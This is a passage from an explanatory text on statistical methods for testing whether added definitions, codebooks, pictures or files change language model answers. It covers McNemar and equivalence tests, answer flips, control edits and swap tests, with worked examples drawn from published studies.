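On a two-answer task, accuracy in both conditions and the change rate determine the number of rescues and corruptions. The counts below are calculated from Casanova and colleagues' averages, scaled to 1,000 items, and are not reported in the paper. At baseline the model gets 803 items right and 197 wrong. The right definition changes 113 answers and increases the number of correct answers by 17, so it must rescue 65 items and corrupt 48. It therefore rescues 33.0% of the items the model got wrong at baseline and corrupts 6.0% of those it got right.

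Is a gain of 17 out of 1,000 more than luck? The 887 items on which the two conditions agree have no bearing on this. If the definition made no difference to the model's true accuracy, each changed item would be as likely to be a rescue as a corruption, like the toss of a fair coin. The statistician Quinn McNemar built a test on this idea in 1947. His statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

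(65 − 48)² / (65 + 48) = 289/113 ≈ 2.56

If the true difference were zero, a value at least this large would occur about 11% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.11), so the gain is not significant at the usual 5% level. The standard error of the difference is about 1.06 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to +3.8 points.

The interval contains zero, but it also contains a gain of 3.5 points, which many users would welcome, so these data do not show that the definition leaves accuracy unchanged. With 5,000 items and the same proportions, the statistic would be 12.8 and the gain would be highly significant. Casanova and colleagues had 45 samples of 1,000, so this single hypothetical sample is no reason to doubt the gain in their study.

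A test's power is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. If the true gain were 1.7 points and 11.3% of items changed, McNemar's test on 1,000 items would detect the gain only about 36% of the time. To reach 80%, the researcher would need about 3,100 items. With independent runs on different items, the researcher would need about 8,300 items per run, because differences in difficulty between items add noise that cancels out when both conditions use the same items.

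*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows that a given difference in accuracy is harder to detect when more answers change. The paper studies changes to the model itself, such as compression, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory and time, but the same statistics apply to added information. A net gain of 17 is very strong evidence of an improvement if it consists of 17 rescues and no corruptions, because the McNemar statistic is then 17 instead of 2.56. When added information changes many answers in both directions, a real gain is therefore especially likely to go unnoticed.

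### Showing that a difference is small

Researchers who want to claim that accuracy did not change need a test designed for that claim. They first fix a margin, the largest difference they are prepared to treat as none, and they must do so before they see the results. An equivalence test then starts from the assumption that the true difference lies outside the margin and looks for evidence against it. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests. One tests whether the true difference is greater than minus the margin, the other whether it is less than plus the margin, and both have to succeed. At the 5% level this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits entirely inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because each test leaves out 5% at its own end.)

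In the example, the 90% interval for the gain runs from −0.05 to +3.45 points. With a margin of 5 points, the observed gain of 1.7 is 6.3 standard errors above −5 and 3.1 below +5. Both distances exceed the required 1.645, so the test passes, and the researcher can conclude that the definition changes accuracy by less than 5 points. With a margin of 2 points, the gain is only 0.3 points, or 0.28 standard errors, below +2, so the test fails. The data therefore show neither that the definition raises accuracy nor that its effect is smaller than 2 points.

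A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models' performance on the same kinds of puzzle in English and Korean, with a margin of 10 points. All 12 models that performed above the floor passed the equivalence test, but McNemar's test found significant differences of at most 4.8 points between the languages for four of them. Whether such differences are negligible depends on whether 10 points is a reasonable margin. With that margin, a company that sorts 10,000 complaints a year would treat up to 1,000 additional errors as no change.

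*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests whether models can report on their own internal computation, reports the smallest margin at which the equivalence test would have passed instead of choosing a margin. In the toxicity example, that margin is about 3.45 points. Readers can compare it with whatever difference matters to them.

Equivalence often takes more items than researchers have. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number needed when the true difference is zero:

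*n* = ((1.645 + 0.842) / margin)² × share of items that switch between right and wrong

With a switching share of 11.3% and a margin of 2 points, the formula gives about 1,750 items. Singh describes this as enough for 80% power, but the formula allows for only one of the two tests failing. If the true difference is zero, either test can fail, and the power is 60%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula gives about 2,400 items, which restores the power to 80%. This number still assumes that the true difference is zero. If the true gain were 1.7 points, a researcher would need almost 80,000 items to show that it is below 2.

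Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model is as good as the original. None had a margin stated in advance or came with the item-by-item results needed to run the test. In other comparisons where such results were public, the median share of items that switched was about five times the median net difference. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right.

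Pairing the two answers to each of the bus company's 200 complaints makes the estimate somewhat more precise. If the definitions correct 12 answers and spoil 12, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy extends 4.8 points either side of zero, compared with about 8 for two independent runs. That is narrow enough to show equivalence within 5 points, but not within 2. If no answers changed, the company could be 95% confident that the definitions change fewer than about 1.5% of answers to complaints of this kind, and therefore shift accuracy by less than about 1.5 points. Unchanged answers are thus much stronger evidence than an unchanged score that the definitions have little effect.

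Passing an equivalence test supports only the premise that accuracy did not change. The added information may still have changed many answers, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

### Changes without any new content

A high change rate does not show that the model used the added information, because answers also change for reasons unrelated to content. Such changes tend to leave accuracy unchanged.

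In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) showed this in compressed models. They defined flips as answers that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Six compression methods changed accuracy by no more than 2 points on seven standard tests, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Compression made the models' arithmetic less precise but gave them no new information.

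Dutta and colleagues were puzzled that changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly balanced. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a change to a wrong answer has only about one chance in three of making it right, so random disturbance should lower the score. They explained the balance by the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most probable options. For Llama2-70b on a broad general-knowledge exam, this gap averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. A small disturbance is more likely to change an answer when the gap is narrow, so wrong answers changed more often. Under one 4-bit compression method, 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones changed.

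Suppose a model with those rates starts at 60% accuracy on 1,000 questions. It loses 30 of its 600 right answers and changes 53 of its 400 wrong ones. If a third of those 53 become right, the model gains about 18 right answers, so accuracy falls by only 1.2 points although 83 answers have changed. Dutta and colleagues found that the actual share is usually above a third, so the gains offset even more of the losses. Toxicity labels have only two values, so every wrong label that changes becomes right, and a meaningless disturbance could even raise the score.

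*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) links these changes to shifts in probability, measured by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the probability of "delay" rises from 0.90 to 0.97 and there is only one alternative, total variation is 0.07. Felicio made 802 altered copies of 19 open models, using nine methods that included adding random noise to the weights. The share of next-token choices that changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. On that pattern, an average shift of 0.07 would change about 7% of choices even if the cause were noise. Felicio altered the models and not the prompts, so the experiments don't establish that added text follows the same ratio. They show that KL divergence, the measure most papers report, is a less reliable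 guide than total variation to the number of changed choices when the models or the texts differ.

Some answers change even when the researcher alters nothing. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on about 25,000 test questions with the same command, and 1.3% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Using different hardware or software that should in theory give identical results raised this to as much as 2.8%. Accuracy moved by no more than 0.14 points in any of these runs. The answers change because computers round intermediate results, so the order of additions affects the total, and that order can depend on which other requests the machine is processing. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far small decision models can be compressed, measures this background variation by rerunning the uncompressed model with its inputs grouped and ordered differently.

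Kübler and colleagues use such results to criticise flips as a measure of damage. One 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B switched 8.7% of answers and lost no accuracy, while another switched 9.0% and lost 0.79 points, a highly significant decline. They add that nobody can say in principle how many flips to expect when nothing is wrong, whereas McNemar's test has a natural reference point, which is that changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right are equally likely. That is a good reason to prefer McNemar's test when the question is whether a model has become worse. But the test does not settle whether a model used a definition, because a model can use one and still be equally likely to change its answers in either direction. To answer that question, researchers need to create a reference point for the change rate itself, which is possible.

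### Finding the right comparison

A control edit alters the input without adding relevant content, for example by reordering the definitions, paraphrasing the instructions, or inserting unrelated text of the same length as the definitions. Such an edit can change many predictions. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) changed 21.2% of predictions by reversing the order of a codebook's entries. A smaller share of labels, 11.3%, changed when Casanova and colleagues added the right definition, though the tasks and most of the models differed. Casanova and colleagues did not test paraphrases or unrelated text, so the 11.3% alone cannot show how much of the change was due to the definition's content.

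The bus company could test whether the content of the definitions matters with four runs over the same 200 complaints: the baseline, a repeat of the baseline, a version with an unrelated page, and a version with the definitions. Suppose that, compared with the baseline, the repeat changes 3 answers, the unrelated page 26 and the definitions 30. The definitions seem to have a large effect compared with the repeat, but almost none compared with the unrelated page. If 12 complaints changed in both versions, then 18 changed only with the definitions and 14 only with the unrelated page. McNemar's test, applied this time to whether an answer changed, gives (18 − 14)²/32 = 0.5, or *p* ≈ 0.48. These counts give the company no evidence that the content of the definitions mattered. It should try several unrelated pages, since a single one might be unusually disruptive or harmless.

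The content of the definitions could still have an effect even if unrelated text changed just as many answers. Unrelated text mostly changes answers the model was unsure about, and it can change them in any direction. If 25 of the 30 answers changed by the definitions moved from "delay" to "other", and all 25 concerned waits under twenty minutes, the twenty-minute rule would explain the changes far better than noise. The direction of the changes is also the evidence in the toxicity study, where narrow definitions lowered the share of toxic labels and broad ones raised it.

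The same design works for outputs that have no single right answer. In *RINI* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote research proposals around an idea that an earlier paper had already published. The prompt included either an excerpt from that paper or one of similar length from a paper on the same topic that did not contain the idea. The instructions and the amount of background literature were the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the relevant content much better than a comparison with a prompt with no excerpt would. A score then measured how much novelty each proposal claimed beyond what the earlier paper left open.

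Across three studies, providing the earlier paper made no clear difference to this score. The estimated reduction was −0.17 (95% interval −0.51 to +0.15), so the point estimate was a slight increase instead of the expected reduction. But human annotators read 175 pairs of proposals from the third study and found that, of those written with the paper, 137 recognised its relevance, 61 correctly credited it with the idea, and 69 made a narrower claim to the idea than the paired proposals written without it.

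The score missed much of this because it added up unsupported claims over the whole proposal, so a model that gave up its claim to one idea could offset that by claiming another. Seventy-one proposals presented another feature as their new contribution, and in 37 of them the same paper had already described that feature too. The two measures, whether the score fell and whether the main claim narrowed, agreed in only about 52% of pairs, barely more than chance. Two proposals written separately will differ somewhat even with identical prompts, so some of the 69 would have been narrower by luck, but luck is a much less plausible explanation for the 61 that credited the right paper.

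## Prior knowledge and how much an instruction can add

A score can also stay flat because there was little for the added information to correct. Information can only remove errors that the model makes for lack of it, and only where the model can apply it. Let *a* be the baseline accuracy, *m* the share of errors that come from missing information, and *k* the share of those errors that the model gets right once it has the information. The content of the information can then raise accuracy by at most

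(1 − *a*) × *m* × *k*

The bus company's model gets 20% of complaints wrong. If a tenth of those errors come from missing information and the model applies the definitions perfectly, accuracy rises by 0.20 × 0.10 × 1, or 2 percentage points. If the model applies them in only half of these cases, accuracy rises by 1 point, and even that gain disappears if the longer prompt turns 1.25% of its correct answers into errors.

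The company can estimate *m* by reading the errors. Perhaps 25 of the 40 are sorting mistakes by the staff, 11 are complaints about two things at once, and 4 are short waits that only the twenty-minute rule would move out of "delay". Perfect use of the definitions would correct those four answers and make no correct answer wrong. But four changes would all be in the same direction one time in eight by chance, so even this result would not be statistically significant. With about 400 complaints, the company would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

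The more of an instruction a model could have worked out for itself, the less the instruction can improve accuracy, because fewer errors are left to correct. In the toxicity study, for instance, models working without the definition tended to do better when their own explanation of toxicity already resembled it.

### One codebook scored three ways

The political coding study by He and colleagues shows how much the gain from a single codebook can vary with the question. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on news sentences with two marked parties, such as a human rights activist and the Algerian security forces. Each model had to name what the first party did to the second.

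The coding scheme has 15 categories, including AID, THREATEN and PROTEST. They are divided into four groups (verbal cooperation, material cooperation, verbal conflict and material conflict), which are combined into two broader ones, cooperation and conflict. If an activist announces a hunger strike, the code is THREATEN, which is verbal conflict. If he carries it out, the code is PROTEST, which is material conflict. If he ends it after negotiations, the code is YIELD, which is material cooperation.

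The baseline prompt listed only the category names. A compact codebook added short definitions, and an enriched one also added examples and rules for difficult cases. On 1,033 sentences, the four models had these average macro-F1 scores (the mean of the F1 scores for the separate categories, so that a rare category counts as much as a common one):

| Categories scored | Names alone | Enriched codebook | Gain | Share of the possible gain |
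|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.893 | 0.914 | 0.021 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.597 | 0.808 | 0.211 | 52% |
| 15 | 0.457 | 0.633 | 0.176 | 32% |

The models always chose among the 15 categories, and the researchers derived the two coarser codes from those choices, so all three rows score the same answers to the same prompts. Someone who saw only the first row might conclude that the codebook hardly mattered. Mistral-7B's score on that row's measure even fell slightly, from 0.913 to 0.900, while its score on the 15 categories rose from 0.409 to 0.617.

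A model can make the two-way distinction almost entirely from the ordinary meanings of "cooperation" and "conflict". The ordinary meaning of "protest", however, doesn't reveal that an announced protest belongs in another category. Nor would anyone guess from the names that peacekeepers sent to help count as AID and not MOBILIZE, or that halting military aid counts as SANCTION. The names convey the typical cases, but the people who wrote the codebook decided where the boundaries between categories lie. A model that codes an announced hunger strike as PROTEST makes an error on the 15-way and 4-way scores but not on the 2-way score, because PROTEST and the correct code are both conflict. The gain was largest with four categories, probably because many of the added rules separate words from deeds, which is the distinction the four categories add to the two.

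A low baseline does not guarantee a large gain. On a second benchmark of 802 sentences, which had only the two categories, the average score was 0.757 with the names and 0.794 with the enriched codebook, a gain of less than 4 points out of a possible 24. He and colleagues point out that broad tone is enough to classify many of these sentences. The codebook also cannot correct any errors in the answer key, which comes from an earlier study that translated event types from other datasets into this scheme. He and colleagues call that translation approximate.

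The study also gives a rough idea of *k*. An older, specialised system turns the codebook into short statements, tests each one against the sentence, and combines the results with a hand-built decision tree. It scored 0.824 on the 15 categories, compared with 0.633 for the models with the enriched codebook. Much of the remaining gap may therefore come from difficulty applying the rules rather than a lack of rules, although the people who built the tree may have added their own knowledge.

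He and colleagues then checked whether better scores meant that the models were following the rules. Reversing the order of the enriched codebook's entries changed 21.2% of predictions on the 312 sentences tested but raised accuracy only from 0.619 to 0.625. A model that only applied the definitions would have given the same answers in either order.

In another test, neutral labels such as LABEL_1 replaced the category names. The models still reached an F1 of 0.519 with the enriched codebook, compared with 0.152 when the prompt contained solved examples but no full definitions. The models could therefore work from definitions to a considerable extent.

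A final test gave each definition the name of a different category. If the definition of PROTEST now had the name MOBILIZE, the correct answer for a hunger strike was MOBILIZE. Scores fell to between 0.064 and 0.191, depending on the type of prompt. He and colleagues caution against concluding that familiar names overrode the definitions, because they had renamed only the entries themselves. The instruction at the top still used PROTEST as the code for a protest that makes a request, the sample outputs still used the old names, and some definitions mentioned other categories by their old names. A model that answered PROTEST may have been relying on the word's usual meaning or following the instruction, so the test can't show why the models did not adopt the new names.

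### The dispute over pictures in translation

Researchers in multimodal machine translation, where a system receives a picture along with the sentence to translate, worked for years on a similar question. Most used Multi30K, a collection of about 30,000 English photo captions with translations. Adding the photos barely changed the scores, and many researchers suspected that the systems ignored the photos.

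Elliott (2018), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Translation*, tested whether three English-to-German systems used the photos supplied with captions. Each system translated 1,014 captions with the matching photos and then with the photos shuffled into five random orders. Meteor, a score from 0 to 100 for similarity to a reference translation, stayed at 57.3 for one system and fell from 57.0 to 56.8 for another. The third system depended most on having the right photo. Its score fell from 55.0 to 53.3, though it was also the lowest of the three with the matching photos.

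Elliott also compared the probabilities that the systems gave to the reference translations. By this measure, the first system did significantly better with the right photos, although its Meteor score had not changed, and the second did not. Each measure therefore picked out two sensitive systems, but not the same two. (Only the third was sensitive by both, which may be why Elliott's online abstract counts one sensitive system and the paper counts two.)

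Part of the explanation is that the German translators had worked without seeing the photos. Elliott cites a study in which people revised the translations while looking at the photos, and only 13% of the German test captions needed any change. If that figure is right, even a perfect system could use the photos to improve only about one caption in eight, often by a single word.

In *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues (2019) tested this explanation by removing words from English captions. They trained a text-only system and three systems that also received photos to translate the captions into French. The table below covers the photo system that gained most when nouns were missing. The first column of numbers compares it with the text-only system, and the second shows the effect of giving it the wrong photos.

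| Words missing from the captions | Gain over text only (Meteor) | Loss with the wrong photos (Meteor) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Colour words | 0.4 | not reported |
| All after the twelfth word | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| All after the fourth word | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Main nouns for people and things | 4.2 | 9.7 |

The gain with complete captions was not statistically significant. The gain for colours was small mostly because colours made up only 3.1% of the words in the test captions. Among the 247 captions that had lost a colour word, the system translated 32.5% of the colours correctly without photos and 44.5% with them.

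These results show that such systems can use photos, but not that the earlier systems did, because Caglayan and colleagues also removed words from the training captions and so trained new systems for each condition. One example suggests that training on complete captions had led the systems to rely on the text. A caption contained "song" instead of "son". The system trained on complete captions translated the misspelled word, while the one trained on captions without nouns used the photo and correctly wrote *enfant* ("child").

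In *Good for Misconceived Reasons*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2021) built systems with a gate that showed how much information from the photo reached the translation. The gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, learned in training, that multiply the visual information before it joins the text. During training on complete captions, the average gate value fell from above 0.5 to practically zero. In the finished systems, it was about a hundred-billionth at most, so almost nothing from the photos reached the translation.

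Yet these systems scored slightly higher than the text-only one. On one German test set, the better of the two scored 41.96 on BLEU, another measure of similarity to a reference, while the text-only system scored 41.02. To find out where such gains came from, Wu and colleagues replaced the photos with random numbers and retrained. They made 18 comparisons with the text-only system, across three kinds of system, three test sets and two languages. The versions with photos beat it in 14, and the versions with random numbers beat it in 13.

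They attribute the gains to regularisation, meaning anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. A standard regularisation method without photos produced similar gains. Shrinking the text-only system from 49 million to 2.6 million parameters also raised its BLEU score on the same test set, from 38.33 to 41.02, far more than any photo did. In this case, the systems given photos scored higher although they ignored what was in the pictures.

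When Wu and colleagues masked the words that commonly refer to visible things, about 45% of the text, the content of the photos affected the score. The text-only system scored 11.39. Their other system, which looks up related photos for each caption, scored 12.08 with random numbers and 16.67 with real photos. Its average gate value was 0.011, much higher than before.

Today's vision-language models, which are trained on both pictures and text, are far more capable, but the pattern is similar. Uramová, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *IMGMT*, asked four of them to translate the labels in diagrams, maps and infographics. The models always received the exact text of the labels, with or without the picture. On chrF, a score based on overlapping characters, the picture changed the results as follows:

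- Kimi K3: from 62.76 to 62.95
- GPT-5.6 Luna: from 62.29 to 62.30
- Claude Haiku 4.5: from 58.04 to 57.94
- Qwen3.5: from 60.18 to 57.43, the only significant difference

About 60% of the labels are proper names, and pictures seldom help with those. Uramová and colleagues conclude that either the labels were already unambiguous or the models did not use the pictures reliably. Their test can't distinguish between these explanations, and they call the dataset a poor choice for measuring what pictures contribute.

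Results differ when the sentence leaves something open. In *When Are Images Needed in Multimodal Machine Translation?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,053 English sentences by what a translator into Chinese would need. In "He sat on the bank of the river", the sentence makes clear which kind of bank is meant. In "He is holding a bat", only a picture can show whether the bat is an animal. They found that pictures helped mainly with sentences of the second kind, which made up 41% of the collection. They drew mainly on datasets designed to contain ambiguity, so ordinary text would contain far fewer such sentences. Given only the sentence, a small program could determine fairly well when to use the picture, and translation quality stayed about the same with far fewer pictures.

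*OmniFusion* (2025) reports a similar result on CoMMuTE, a test made of ambiguous sentences, where a text-only model was generally weaker than systems that saw the picture. But even when a model needs the picture, it may not use it well. *VIDA* (2026), which introduces another collection of such sentences, points out that better visual perception does not guarantee that a model will reliably use what it sees.

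### Taking the prior away

If a model can't answer from prior knowledge, an unchanged score is much stronger evidence that it ignores the added information. Researchers can arrange this by removing words from captions or by inventing the facts, as Du and colleagues did for half of the entities in their questions. A model has never read about an invented country, so if it names the capital given in the prompt, it almost certainly took the answer from there. An invented name can still hint at an answer, though. If the name sounds Spanish, the model may guess that the official language is Spanish.

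Real facts from after the model's training avoid this artificiality, but using them requires knowing when the training data ends, which developers do not always state precisely. Some recent facts are also easy to predict from older ones. For example, a model that has never seen a city's population for this year can estimate it from last year's. The safest check in either case is to ask the questions without the added information and see how many the model gets right.

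*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes this check in a test with arbitrary rules. Each of its 160 tasks, 110 on a computer and 50 with a simulated robot, comes with three alternative rules, for 480 combinations. In one task, the model rewrites three messages to customers. The first rule requires a lowercase first letter and capitals for the rest, the second requires the reverse, and the third requires every word to begin with a capital. Nothing in the task suggests which rule applies, and a model that acts out of habit can satisfy at most one of them.

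To confirm that the rules were needed, Liu and colleagues ran three models on 54 of the tasks without any rule. On the 37 computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded twice, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash once and GLM-5.3-Flash three times. All six successes were guesses that happened to match the rule. With the rule in writing, the same models succeeded on 25, 9 and 8 tasks, respectively. Astra's gain of 62 percentage points would be very hard to explain unless it used the rule.

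The 17 robot tasks in this group show the limits of the design. Arbitrary rules raise *m* almost to 1, but *k* can still be close to zero. GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded on none of these tasks, with or without a written rule. Prior knowledge could not have made the rule redundant, but the unchanged score still does not show that the model ignored it. When Liu and colleagues showed the rule in a video and asked a multiple-choice question about it before the model acted, GLM-5.3-Flash answered every question on the robot tasks correctly but succeeded in only 5.9% of the runs. Astra answered 98.0% correctly and succeeded in 19.6%. In one run, Astra knew the required order of four coloured blocks and picked up the right one first, but failed to get it to settle in its place and gave up.

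When researchers can't remove the model's prior knowledge, they can have the model write a file from memory, then compare its results with that file to its results with a file that contains the new information. Both files can affect the model through their length and tone, so a difference in results is better evidence of the content's effect than a comparison with no file would be. Wu and Xiao's test of local definitions had the same structure, since the model in one condition worked with its own explanation of each term.

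Kassis (2026), in *MIMEO*, applied this to files about well-known experts. His program, mimeo, collects a person's published work and condenses it into a file for an AI agent. Using one model, Claude Sonnet 5, he compared files about four experts with no file, a one-line instruction to act as the expert, a profile a model had written from memory, and, for some tests, a keyword search over the same sources.

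In the clearest test, Kassis wrote 20 questions about positions that each came from a single source. The model answered all 20 correctly with the mimeo file, 15 to 17 with keyword search, and at most 10 with the profile from memory or the other prompts that had no sources. The perfect score is weak evidence by itself, because the questions came from the same material as the file. The low scores without sources are more informative, since they show that the model did not already know most of the answers. With only 20 questions, the file's lead of three to five over keyword search is too small to show that the file is better than looking things up. Even five differences that all favored the file would give *p* ≈ 0.06.

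The profile from memory did some harm. In 3 or 4 of the 20 answers given with it, depending on the grader, the model attributed a position to the expert that the sources did not support. It never did so with the mimeo file or with no file. The profile apparently led the model to answer when it would otherwise have declined.

On short, open questions, four AI judges tried to tell from an answer which expert's mimeo file the model had received. They were right 63% to 92% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Answers written with the profile from memory were at least as recognisable, so this result does not show that the research behind the files made the answers more recognisable. The model could already imitate these people, and an added file prompted it to do so whether or not the file contained anything new.

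Kassis mainly wanted to know whether the files improved the model's judgement, but his tests of this left almost no room for a gain. In four engineering tasks with planted problems, the model found 95% to 97% of the problems without a file, and 94% to 97% across all conditions. An equivalence test ruled out a difference of 10 points, but scores could have risen by only 3 to 5 points, so the test could have failed only if the file had done harm. On 16 further scenarios, every condition scored between 94% and 100%. Kassis rightly describes the transfer of judgement as unmeasured and does not claim that the files have no effect on it.

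Each of these designs changes the question somewhat, because it shows what a model does when it has nothing else to rely on. A model that follows an arbitrary rule about capital letters may still sort complaints by the everyday meaning of "delay" when that meaning seems good enough.

### Priors that agree and priors that resist

Prior knowledge can keep an instruction from changing a model's answers in two ways. If the instruction matches that knowledge, it is redundant because the answers already follow it. If the instruction conflicts with strong prior knowledge, it may influence the model too weakly to change the answers, which still violate the instruction.

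A simple model makes the difference clearer. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of all the others, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. An answer with a probability of 0.90 has log-odds of ln(0.90/0.10), or about 2.2. Suppose that only two answers are possible and that the instruction always shifts the log-odds by 3 towards the answer it prescribes. (Real instructions are not this regular.)

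| Model's first choice at baseline | The instruction prescribes | Probability of that first choice afterwards | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delay", 0.90 | "delay" | 0.99 | No |
| "Delay", 0.90 | "other" | 0.31 | Yes |
| "Delay", 0.99 | "other" | 0.83 | No |

The instruction has the same influence in all three rows, but only one answer changes. The last row fits the toxicity study, where models' high-confidence errors were harder to correct.

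ICLWorld contains examples of both kinds of prior. One of its tasks uses the puzzle game 2048, in which the player slides numbered tiles together. Two of the rules, to merge as many tiles as possible or to maximise the score, match what players usually try to do. A third, to keep the largest tile in a corner, is described by Liu and colleagues as a departure from the usual aims. Models succeeded far more often with the first two. In another task, where models labelled the difficulty of programming problems, they followed rules based on the number of examples on the screen more often than a rule based on whether the problem's ID number was odd or even. Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that rules are easier to follow when they fit the model's prior knowledge. But the rules may also differ in how hard they are to carry out, since keeping a tile in a corner for a whole game takes more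 planning than merging whatever is available.

The bus company can tell the two cases apart by checking the complaints for which the definitions require a different answer from the model's baseline answer. If there are hardly any, the definitions are mostly redundant. If there are 60 short waits and the model still files them under "delay", it may be using the everyday meaning of the word instead of the twenty-minute rule, or it may be unable to apply the rule at all. To find out which, the company could replace the name "delay" with a meaningless code throughout the prompt and leave the definition unchanged. If the model then moves the short waits to "other", it was able to apply the rule, and the familiar name had kept it from doing so.

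## Tests in which the added information contradicts the model's prior knowledge

Replacing the name "delay" with a meaningless code prevents the model from using what it already knows about the category. In a swap test, researchers instead keep the familiar names but pair them with definitions that contradict them, so that the name and the definition call for different answers.

Suppose the bus company works with three categories and moves each definition to a different name.

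| Category name | Ordinary definition | Definition in the swap test |
|---|---|---|
| delay | late or cancelled buses | fares, tickets and refunds |
| staff conduct | rude or careless employees | late or cancelled buses |
| ticketing | fares, tickets and refunds | rude or careless employees |

A passenger complains that the bus came forty minutes late. Under the swapped definitions, the right answer is "staff conduct". A model that answers "delay" has followed the old mapping, and one that answers "ticketing" has followed neither. The company sorts every answer into one of these three groups and counts them. If there were only two categories, every answer would fit either the old or the new mapping, and a model that followed the new mapping half the time would look the same as one that guessed.

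Some answers fit the new mapping by accident, so the counts need a baseline for comparison. A model that never reads the definitions might get 20% of complaints wrong. Each wrong answer could be either of two names, one of which now carries the definition that fits the complaint. Averaged over the two possible rearrangements, 10% of the model's answers will appear to follow the new mapping. With *J* categories and an error rate of *e*, the average is *e*/(*J* − 1).

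### Reassigned definitions in political texts

Mishra and colleagues ran this test on the American protest reports (CCC), the reports of violence in Pakistan (BFRS) and sentences from party manifestos (Manifesto). For each collection, they made ten random rearrangements and gave Mistral-7B the same 1,000 documents with each one. The table shows the percentage of answers in each group. The figures in brackets are rough estimates for a model that ignores which definition appears under which name. They are calculated with the formula above, using the model's F1 score with the ordinary codebook in place of accuracy.

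| Collection | Categories | New mapping | Old mapping | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | 8 | 10.75 (5) | 55.80 (64) | 33.45 (31) |
| BFRS | 12 | 12.87 (4) | 20.93 (55) | 66.20 (41) |
| Manifesto | 49 | 3.24 (1) | 30.25 (42) | 66.51 (57) |

Adding the CCC codebook left the F1 score nearly unchanged (.658, against .665 for the names alone), with a 95% interval for the change from −.035 to +.020. That result could not show whether the model ignored the definitions or whether they repeated what it had already learned. After the swap, agreement with the original labels fell by roughly 8 points, and the model matched the new mapping about twice as often as expected by chance. The definitions therefore probably had some influence, but most answers still followed the familiar names.

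On CCC, a third of the answers fall in the "neither" column, but the model makes nearly as many such errors with the ordinary codebook, so this share is weak evidence of influence. On BFRS, two-thirds fall in that column, about 25 points more than ordinary errors would account for. Agreement with the original BFRS labels fell from about 55% to 21%, so at least a third of the answers changed.

Length and vocabulary cannot explain those changes, because the swapped prompt contained the same names and definitions as the ordinary one. A change of order is also an unlikely cause, because when He and colleagues reversed the order of a codebook, a fifth of the predictions changed but accuracy stayed about the same. The pairing of names and definitions therefore almost certainly had a large influence on Mistral-7B's predictions on BFRS, although the model seldom gave the answer that the new pairing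 prescribed.

One possible explanation is that a swap weakens the case for both candidates. If a report describes an assassination, the name ASSASSINATION now has a definition that doesn't fit, and the definition that does fit has the wrong name. The model may then choose a third category because less counts against it. Mishra and colleagues caution that their counts show which mapping an answer matches, not what inside the model produced it.

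A smaller test, with 200 documents per collection and a single rearrangement, also included Llama-3.3-70B, a model about ten times larger. It followed the new mapping in 24.5% of cases on both CCC and BFRS, but in none on Manifesto. In all twelve combinations of model and collection in this test, the models followed the old mapping more often than the new one.

### Better scores without more adherence

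A common remedy when a model codes texts badly is to fine-tune it, which means training it further on documents that people have already labelled. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each collection and repeated the swap test. In all six cases, F1 with the ordinary codebook rose, and agreement with the original labels in the swap test rose by between 4.6 and 29.4 points.

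Training did not consistently improve adherence to the reassigned definitions. On CCC, adherence fell by 3.9 points for Mistral-7B and 3.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. It rose only for Llama-3.1-8B on Manifesto, by 2.0 points, and the other three changes were too small to distinguish from zero. We would expect this if names and definitions always agreed during training, because a model could then learn the right answers without using the definitions. A higher score after training is therefore not evidence that a model has started to apply the codebook.

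Solved examples in the prompt had a much stronger effect. For each document, Mishra and colleagues retrieved the most similar training texts and showed them with their labels. They then exchanged two labels, such as PROTEST and RALLY, in the definitions, in the examples, or in both. These are Mistral-7B's F1 scores, the first two columns measured against the exchanged labels and the last against the original ones:

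| Collection | Only definitions exchanged | Definitions and examples exchanged | Nothing exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | .221 | .567 | .677 |
| BFRS | .370 | .739 | .774 |
| Manifesto | .415 | .529 | .551 |

The contrast was even larger when every definition received a new label. The score was at most .025 with ordinary examples and between .485 and .704 with examples that matched the new definitions. So the model could use a new mapping, at least when the examples demonstrated it. The examples alone may explain most of the higher score, because a model that copied the labels of similar texts would also have scored well.

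Most of the protection that the codebook seemed to give against misleading examples on CCC came from its list of category names. Exchanging the labels in the examples redirected 69% of Llama-3.3-70B's answers that had used either label, but only 20% when the prompt also included the ordinary codebook. However, the prompt without the codebook didn't list the category names. Exchanging the labels lowered F1 by .314 with that prompt, by .095 once it included a list of names, and by .072 with the full codebook.

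### Which answers counted as correct

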